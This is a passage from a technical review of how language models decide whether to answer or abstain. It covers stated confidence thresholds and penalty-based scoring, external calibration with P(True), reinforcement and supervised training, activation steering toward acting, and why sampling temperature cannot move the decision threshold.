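| Tulu 3 | 11% | 7% | 5% | 0.52 |

The fourth, OLMo 2, barely responded to the stated probability, so its crossings mean little. OLMo 3's crossing moved in the right direction, but by only 13 points when the threshold rose by 40. Tulu 3's crossing moved slightly in the wrong direction, though its crossings are extrapolations because Moon tested no probability below 20%.

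The last column shows a weakness of the test. Moon estimated how much each decision depended on the stated probability and how much on the model's own judgement of the answer, which Moon had measured separately. For Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, the two had about equal weight. These models may have applied a threshold to a mixture of the two, so the prompt didn't fully control the probability they used. OLMo 3's decisions depended almost entirely on the stated probability, but its crossing still moved too little. That is consistent with a failure to apply the threshold, though Moon notes that the test can't exclude other causes.

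Following the rule on the test doesn't guarantee that a model will apply it when answering questions. Qwen3 14B and Phi-4, which scored 0.46 and 0.31, came much closer to following the rule than the 12 checkpoints did. But when they had to answer questions themselves, they hardly abstained more at higher thresholds, even with the "I abstain" line.

Overconfidence may explain how the models behaved without the extra line, but not how they behaved with it. Qwen3 14B stated at least 90% confidence in 87% of its answers, and Phi-4 did so in 95%. If they applied the rule to those figures, they should have answered nearly everything at every threshold up to 90%. This roughly fits their behaviour without the line, when they abstained on 14% to 19% of the questions. With the line, Qwen3 14B declined about two thirds of the questions and Phi-4 about 40%. That is far too many for models applying a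 threshold to such high confidence, so the line must have changed their decisions in some other way.

Raising the penalty can also show whether confidence is what keeps a model from abstaining. A model that is 95% confident should answer when a wrong answer loses 10 points but abstain when it loses 100, because the threshold rises from 91% to 99%. But a model that is completely certain should answer under any penalty. Wu and colleagues and Zong and colleagues both used scoring rules that avoid this problem, because answering can never score better than abstaining, however confident the model is.

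### RiskEval's extra instruction

Wang and colleagues added an instruction to the RiskEval prompt for models to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer. The instruction changed almost nothing, and they drew a strong conclusion from that result.

The paper words the added instruction in three ways. The appendix's list of prompts gives it as two sentences, "Use your confidence to decide whether to answer or ABSTAIN" and then advice to abstain if "not confident enough". The appendix's description of the experiment gives only one sentence, and the main text quotes a slightly different version of that sentence. All three push the models in the same direction, but it isn't clear which one the models received.

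Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of change to "a deep behavioral prior that cannot be easily overridden by simple prompt engineering". In a figure caption, they say the result confirms that misunderstood instructions were not the cause, and they blame a "deeper inability" to turn uncertainty into decisions. But a habit of answering and an inability to decide are different explanations, and the result is consistent with both. It is also consistent with a misunderstanding, because a model that misread the scoring rule could easily misread a reminder to use it.

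The prompt leaves plenty of room for misunderstanding because the added text never specifies how much confidence is enough. Wang and colleagues withheld the break-even probability to test whether models would adapt without it. A model that applied a 60% confidence threshold could therefore comply with the added text and still answer when a wrong answer lost 100 points.

The order of the requests may also have weakened the instruction. A model that follows the prompt's order writes its best answer, then its confidence, and then decides whether to abstain. Unless it reasons beforehand, it answers before stating the confidence it is supposed to use in that decision. If the reply contained both an answer and "ABSTAIN", the separate model that extracted the final answer had to choose between them. Wang and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

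The paper reports no comprehension check, reversed instruction or positive control. It also gives no confidence intervals for the changes and doesn't specify how small a change would count as none. Two of the three benchmarks used 128 questions per penalty. If the addition had changed 10% of the replies, a comparison at a single penalty could reliably have detected only a net difference of about 8 percentage points or more.

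#### Was the models' confidence too high?

The models evidently processed the prompt, because they returned the numerical confidence it requested. They may still have been correct to answer under the rule, if their confidence was above the threshold. Penalties of 10 to 100 put the threshold between 91% and 99%. On Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the benchmarks, the models' mean stated confidence at these penalties ranged from 51% to 94%, and only Qwen3-Next's was above 91%.

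A mean can't show how many individual decisions broke the rule, but the published policy consistency can. Dividing the normalised regret by the share of decisions that broke the rule then gives the average distance between confidence and threshold in those decisions:

| Model | Mean stated confidence | Decisions that broke the rule | Average distance from the threshold in those decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
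| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 94% | 51% | 5 points |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91% | 85% | 7 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 60% | 14 points |
| Gemma 3n | 88% | 63% | 11 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 38% | 31 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85% | 82% | 12 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 73% | 19 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 76% | 88% | 20 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 74% | 21 points |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 81% | 46 points |

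High stated confidence can explain only the decisions that followed the rule, which were between 12% and 62% of all decisions. For some models, it explains far more than their mean stated confidence suggests. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 had the same mean, but Gemini broke the rule less than half as often, presumably because more of its stated confidences were close to 100%.

The explanation almost accounts for the results of Qwen3-Next and GPT-4.1 mini. They missed the threshold by only 5 to 7 points on average, which could happen if a model writes "95%" whenever it is nearly certain and seldom uses 99%. The explanation clearly fails for GPT-5 nano, which missed by 46 points, unless that model's decisions depended on a much higher confidence than the one it stated. That is possible, since stated confidence can be a poor guide to what a decision depends on, but nothing in RiskEval supports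 it.

The same averages suggest that GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano did not answer every question. GPT-5 mini's mean confidence of 67% is 24 points below the lowest of these thresholds. If it had always answered, its normalised regret would have been at least 0.24, but the published figure is 0.16. It therefore seems to have declined a fair number of the questions on which its confidence was low. For GPT-5 nano, the minimum would have been 0.40 and the published figure is 0.37. Both models apparently understood that they could abstain and sometimes did, although Wang and colleagues write that models "almost never abstain". They failed, however, to abstain more as the penalty rose.

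A fixed disposition has the least support of the remaining explanations. In Zong and colleagues' experiments, telling GPT-5 mini to reply "I don't know" if uncertain made it decline most questions, so simple prompting can change its behaviour a great deal. A failure to apply the rule fits the evidence best, because even the older models in Wu and colleagues' study handled the gamble well when declining was right. Wang and colleagues' ten models may still have misunderstood the instruction, since they were not asked what the penalty implied.

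A follow-up conversation could help separate these two explanations. Researchers could show each model the question, its own answer, its stated confidence and the scoring rule, and ask whether to submit the answer. At 60% confidence and a penalty of 10 points, submitting has an expected score of −3.4. If the model withheld the answer at that penalty but submitted it at a penalty of 0.1, it probably understood the rule but failed to apply it when it first answered. If it submitted the answer at both penalties, the researchers could ask it for the break-even probability to find out whether it could do the calculation.

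## What can set the threshold besides the prompt?

If an operator can't rely on a threshold written in the prompt, ordinary software can apply the threshold to the model's answers, training can build it into the weights, or engineers can alter the model's activations or the randomness of its sampling.

| Method | What it changes | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| External threshold | Which answers reach the user | A confidence score and some graded questions | Questions unlike the graded ones |
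| Training with a fixed penalty | The model's default threshold | A separate model for each penalty | Very high penalties, where the model may stop answering |
| Training to follow a stated threshold | The response to a number in the prompt | Examples at many thresholds | Unfamiliar thresholds and wordings |
| Steering, or training on a steered copy | Mainly the criterion | Access to activations or weights | Models that are already too ready to act |
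| Sampling temperature | Randomness | One setting | Any task that needs a particular threshold |

### A threshold outside the model

With an external threshold, the model only supplies an answer and a score, and software makes the comparison. Moon tested a version with four steps:

1. Tell the model never to abstain, and record its answer.
2. In a fresh conversation, show the model the question and that answer, and ask whether the answer is correct, with the options "True" and "False". Take the probability of "True" as a share of the two options' total, and average it over both orders of the options. This is P(True).
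3. Use graded questions to convert P(True) into a probability of being right.
4. Give the answer if that probability is above t, and otherwise abstain.

The third step matters because P(True) can be far too high. When Moon compared the raw values with a threshold of 0.75, the models scored worse than they would have by abstaining on everything. Moon therefore fitted an isotonic regression, a step function that never decreases. If 60% of the graded answers with a P(True) around 0.95 were right, the function converts 0.95 to 0.60.

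Raising t can't increase coverage under this method, because the software compares the same probability with a higher bar. Moon's 12 checkpoints had barely responded to a threshold in the prompt, but with the external threshold their coverage fell as it should:

| t | Questions answered | Accuracy on those | Gain over always abstaining | Gain with perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46% | 71% | 0.092 | 0.237 |
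| 0.75 | 17% | 82% | 0.012 | 0.119 |
| 0.9 | 4% | 89% | 0.001 | 0.047 |

The gains are in points per question, with t points for abstaining. Perfect selection means answering exactly the questions the model gets right. The external threshold achieved about 39% of the gain possible with perfect selection at t = 0.5, but only 10% at t = 0.75. It fell short because these small models can't distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones well enough, and moving a threshold doesn't change that.

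With the "I abstain" line in the prompt, the same models had answered 7% to 9% of the questions at every threshold. The external threshold scored clearly higher at 0.5, but at 0.75 the difference was too small to tell which was better. When Moon compared sets of questions of equal size, P(True) was not clearly better than the models' own abstentions at picking out right answers, so the gain at 0.5 probably came from answering more questions.

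These results also depend on having graded questions of the same kind. When Moon recalibrated on TriviaQA's general quiz questions and applied the result to PopQA's more obscure facts, the models answered 29% of the questions at t = 0.75 and scored 0.066 points below always abstaining. Since the gain equals coverage × (accuracy − t), only about 52% of those answers must have been right. With the datasets swapped, the models were too cautious but still scored slightly above always abstaining. The staircase never reverses the ranking of the answers, so both errors come from a misplaced threshold. If users started asking harder questions, an operator would have to grade new answers to detect the problem.

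A modest number of graded questions can be enough to set an external threshold. For the released OLMo 3 model at t = 0.75, the external threshold lost points with 100 graded questions, gained 0.023 points per question with 200, and gained 0.036 with all 2,540. Abstaining scores 0 on this scale.

### Training a better confidence score

Another way to improve an external threshold is to train the score it uses. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Qwen3-4B-Instruct and mathematics problems to compare this with training the model to follow a threshold in the prompt.

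To train the model to follow a threshold t stated in the prompt, Wu, Liu and colleagues drew t at random between 0 and 1 for each problem, stated Kalai and colleagues' penalty rule and rewarded the model by that rule. This seems about as direct as training for threshold compliance can be, yet in preliminary runs the abstention rate hardly depended on t. The model abstained too often even at t = 0, where wrong answers lose no points. The researchers attribute this to noise from constantly changing t. The penalty also grows without limit as t approaches 1 (99 points at t = 0.99), which may have made the training less stable.

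Their second method leaves the threshold out of the prompt. The model states a probability p with its answer, and software withholds the answer if p is below t. To reward the stated probability, they averaged the score over all possible thresholds, after rescaling it so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 2t − 1. With v = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

reward = ∫₀ᵖ (2v − 1) dt + ∫ₚ¹ (2t − 1) dt = 2pv − p²

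The first integral covers thresholds below p, where the answer counts, and the second covers thresholds above p, where the software abstains. If the answer's true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p = q. When q is 60%, the expected reward is 0.36 for a stated confidence of 60% and 0.27 for a stated confidence of 90%.

On BeyondAIME, a set of hard mathematics problems, the trained model's ratio of right to wrong answers, averaged over thresholds, rose by 0.806 on a log scale compared with answering everything, while GPT-5's rose by 0.207. If these are natural logarithms, the ratios grew by factors of about 2.2 and 1.2. The small model isn't necessarily more reliable than GPT-5, because each figure compares a model only with itself when it answers everything. The skill also transferred to SimpleQA's factual questions, which were not used in training.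 The small model's calibration error there was similar to that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer of the questions correctly.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) uses a logarithmic scoring rule for the same purpose. *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* (MIT EECS) reports that a related method, RLCR, cut calibration error by up to 90% without lowering accuracy, on both familiar and new tasks.

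Simpler training can fail. When Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 to state its recalibrated P(True), two of the three resulting models gave 29% for about 99% of their answers. The same method worked better on Qwen2.5 7B, though in only one run.

### One model for each penalty

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, put the penalty into the training reward, with the same payoffs as RiskEval. They trained a separate model for each penalty, so each had only one threshold to learn. These are results for three versions of Qwen3.5-4B on difficult problems from the MATH benchmark:

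| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score if errors cost 1 | Score if errors cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 11.4% | About 0% | 0.77 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 88% | 6.3% | 6% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 63% | 2.8% | 34% | 0.60 | 0.35 |

The scores follow from the published rates. The model trained with a penalty of 10 gave about 9 fewer wrong answers per hundred problems than the model trained without a penalty, but also 26 fewer right ones. It therefore scores higher only if a wrong answer loses more than about 3 points.

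High penalties for wrong answers can make training collapse. On logic puzzles, a smaller model trained with a penalty of 20 learned to abstain on everything, which scores 0. A much better policy was possible, since the model trained with a penalty of 10 scored 0.56 under a penalty of 20. The collapse probably happened because an untrained model gets so many puzzles wrong that abstaining scores higher than answering, and once it stops answering, it has no successes to learn from. The model trained with a penalty of 10 nearly collapsed too. It abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles around step 80, but on only 10% by step 300.

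Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model on several penalties and stated the current one in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose only weakly with the penalty, and it did not match the separate models trained on one penalty each. When errors were heavily penalized, the separate models also scored higher than a method that applied a threshold to the confidence a model had been trained to state. An operator can therefore get better decisions by fixing the penalty in training, but needs a separate model for each penalty. *TruthRL* (2026) describes a similar fixed reward for factual questions, which reduced wrong answers while keeping accuracy high.

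Mohamadi and colleagues argue that training is necessary because prompts can't override a model's habit of answering. In their tests, 11 frontier models rarely abstained at stated penalties from 1 to 100. This result agrees with RiskEval, but their conclusion is too strong because several models in the emergency triage study followed stated costs closely.

### Teaching a model to read the threshold

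Moon tried supervised training instead. The data were 2,276 quiz questions, each with the scoring rule at t = 0.5 and at t = 0.9, as well as with no rule and with an instruction never to abstain. Under the scoring rule, the target reply was an answer if OLMo 3's recalibrated P(True) was above t, and "I don't know" otherwise. Moon later trained a second version with four thresholds. The table gives the share of new questions that each answered, next to the external threshold that both should have imitated:

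| t | Trained on two thresholds | Trained on four thresholds | External threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% | 64% (in training) | 68% |
| 0.5 | 31% (in training) | 27% (in training) | 36% |
| 0.6 | 4% | 19% | 27% |
| 0.75 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0% (in training) | 0% (in training) | 1% |

The first version answered fewer questions at a threshold of 0.3 than at 0.5, the reverse of what the rule requires. Its training data may partly explain this. At t = 0.9, only 3% of the questions had an answer as their target, so the model could learn to decline at 0.9 without learning how thresholds work. Training on another model's results worked just as well, so the model also seems to have learned which questions are generally hard rather than which ones OLMo 3 itself gets wrong.

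Training on four thresholds gave a much smoother decline, including at thresholds not used in training. But this version also had 50% more training examples, and Moon trained it only once. It still failed a test Moon had fixed beforehand, because at thresholds not used in training, its choices matched the external threshold at the same t no better than they matched it at neighbouring trained values.

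Both versions were fragile. Putting "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised the share of questions answered at t = 0.75 from 1% to about 93% in the first version, and from 6% to 93% in the second. When the prompt stated a penalty instead of a threshold, neither version answered less as the penalty rose from 1 to 4 points. The models had learned to respond to a number in one particular sentence. The outcome also depends on the model. After the same two-threshold training, Qwen2.5 7B scored higher at the unseen threshold of 0.75 than it would have by always abstaining.

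DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had far more success with their handover task by training Qwen3.5-9B to write out the calculation. Each training reply converts the accuracy quoted in the prompt to an error rate, multiplies it by the cost ratio R and compares the result with 1. For an accuracy of 80% and a ratio of 4, the expected cost of acting is 4 × 0.20 = 0.8, so the model should act. At a ratio of 10, the expected cost is 2, so the model should hand over.

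They trained the model on hotel bookings, loans and toxic comments, then tested it on film preferences as well. It made the right choice in all 300 film cases for each of three ways of stating the costs. The only score below 100% on any task was 98.3%, which the paper attributes to a case where both choices cost the same. Without this training, reasoning and stated costs had reached 79% at a ratio of 4. But the test used the same six ratios as the training, so it shows that the procedure carries over to a new subject but not that it works for new ratios.

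The model also depended on the accuracy quoted in the prompt. Without it, the score fell to about 84% overall and to 48–68% at a ratio of 4. The model still did the arithmetic correctly but made up an accuracy, usually 75–85%. With any figure in that range, it would act at ratios of 2 and 4 and hand over at 8 or more, regardless of the case. The 84% is therefore little evidence that the model could identify the cases it was likely to get wrong.

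Moon's models had to estimate their own chance of being right and decide without writing out any reasoning, while DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's model could read the probability and had learned to write out its reasoning. Either difference could explain why the results differ. But if the probability and the costs are available as numbers, one line of code can make the comparison without any training. The trained model is useful mainly when those numbers have to be extracted from text.

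### Steering the model towards acting

Kumaran and colleagues changed how often Gemma abstained by steering its confidence. Dong and colleagues instead steered models' readiness to act. For each model, they trained a linear classifier to predict the model's own Yes or No answers in FLIPACT from its activations about 60% of the way through the network. They then added the classifier's direction to the activations while the model worked on When2Call, the tool-calling benchmark.

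The criterion c moved towards acting in all five models. The largest change was in the January 2025 release of Mistral-Small-24B, which called a tool in 55% of cases, up from 37%, as c fell from 0.39 to −0.13. In Qwen3.5-27B, random directions of the same size had as much effect. The result for phi-4 disappeared when the researchers chose the steering strength on one half of the examples and tested it on the other. They also considered only strengths that kept d′ within 25% of its original value, so discriminability stayed stable partly because of how they chose the strength.

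Steering has to run alongside every reply. To make the change permanent, Dong and colleagues used distillation, training four models to reproduce the answer probabilities of their own steered copies on 940 FLIPACT questions. They tested the models on the other 940:

| Model | Criterion τ, before | After | Discriminability a, before | After | Accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
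| Qwen3-8B | +2.33 | −2.11 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 60% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.88 | +0.86 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 65% | 70% |
| Gemma 3 12B | +2.17 | +0.30 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 59% | 61% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +3.47 | +0.19 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 59% | 62% |

No change in discriminability was statistically significant, but an equivalence test ruled out changes larger than 0.12 only for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma. Mistral's drop of 0.17 might be real. Qwen3-8B overshot, going from too reluctant to too ready by about the same amount.

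The shift also appeared on six other benchmarks, which ask for judgments such as whether to call a tool, ask a question or do one step of a plan before another. The criterion moved towards acting in all 23 combinations of model and benchmark that the researchers could score. The area under the curve changed by at most 0.02 on the five benchmarks where they could compute it. This is stronger evidence that distillation does not change discriminability than the FLIPACT slopes are.

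Part of the shift was a preference for the word "Yes", since most of the shift on FLIPACT changed sign when the researchers reversed the questions. They then distilled two of the models again from copies that simply favoured "Yes". On the two benchmarks without Yes/No answers, the models distilled from steered copies moved further than those distilled from the "Yes"-favouring copies, so more than a preference for a word had carried over. In Qwen3-8B, however, that preference alone produced half to three quarters of the shift.

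This helped models that had acted too rarely, raising their balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of case) by up to 6 points. For models that had acted too often, balanced accuracy mostly fell by up to 4 points or barely changed, but Mistral lost about 10 points on When2Tool, another tool-use benchmark. Mistral already reported needing a tool in nearly every case that required one, so pushing it towards acting could do little except add false alarms.

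Adding a constant to the answer word's score is much simpler than steering and often works as well. Dong and colleagues tested this on benchmarks with a fixed answer word, using 50 labelled examples to choose the constant. It did as well as steering in 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. An operator can therefore move the threshold without changing the activations when a single word determines the decision and its score is available.

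Training on the correct FLIPACT answers instead raised discriminability in all four models, moved their criteria close to zero and improved accuracy by 17 to 24 points. The criterion shift from distillation carried over to the other benchmarks, but this gain in discriminability did not. It seems easier to teach a model to be bolder in general than to recognize when boldness is warranted.

### Why temperature is a poor control

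Sampling temperature is the easiest setting to change. At temperature T, the software divides every token's score by T before applying softmax. For a decision between two words, this divides the log-odds by T. A model whose log-odds of acting are −2 acts 12% of the time at T = 1 and 27% of the time at T = 2. But the log-odds stay negative, so not acting remains likelier at any temperature. A higher temperature makes the choice more random, but changing T can't move the point where acting and not acting are equally likely.

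Longer answers are more complicated because temperature can change the answer itself. In a preregistered study, Cacioli tested whether changing the temperature acts like changing the payoffs in an experiment with people, which should move the criterion without affecting discriminability. Each of three models answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures (168,000 trials). The study treated right answers as signal and wrong answers as noise, and used the average log probability of the answer's tokens as the evidence.

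The prediction failed because the area under the curve rose by 0.07 to 0.15 between T = 0.1 and T = 2, far more than the preregistered margin of 0.016. The criterion moved as well. Accuracy fell in every condition (from 59% to 34% for the Llama 3 8B base model on TriviaQA), so the rise doesn't reflect greater knowledge. Cacioli attributes it to a wider spread of log probabilities, which made right and wrong answers easier to separate. The criterion here describes confidence in answers the models had already given, so its movement doesn't show that temperature makes a model more or less willing to answer.

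Cacioli also tried a cautious system prompt. The two instruction-tuned models then refused 8% to 11% of the questions, but the criterion moved by at most 0.11, and discriminability fell by 0.11 to 0.25. For these small models, the prompt was no better than temperature at moving the criterion without changing discriminability.

d′ and c assume equal spreads, which would give a slope of 1 for z(H) against z(FA). In the study, the slopes at T = 1 were between 0.54 and 0.63 for the two instruction-tuned models, and 0.78 and 0.84 for the base model. Instruction tuning may therefore make the assumption less accurate, although only Llama 3 8B was tested in both base and instruction-tuned versions.

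Cacioli suggests that instruction tuning mainly moved Llama's criterion. On TriviaQA, the base and tuned models differed by 0.48 in the criterion, c, but by only 0.06 in d_a, a form of d′ that allows for unequal spreads. But the area under the ROC curve was clearly lower for the tuned model, at 0.77 against 0.84, which indicates a loss of discriminability. If the underlying distributions were normal, the tuned model's d_a of 1.39 would give an area of Φ(1.39/√2), or 0.84. Normal distributions evidently fit the tuned model badly, so the area is the safer measure for the comparison. The automatic scoring also marked about 30% of right answers as wrong, which makes all of these estimates less certain.
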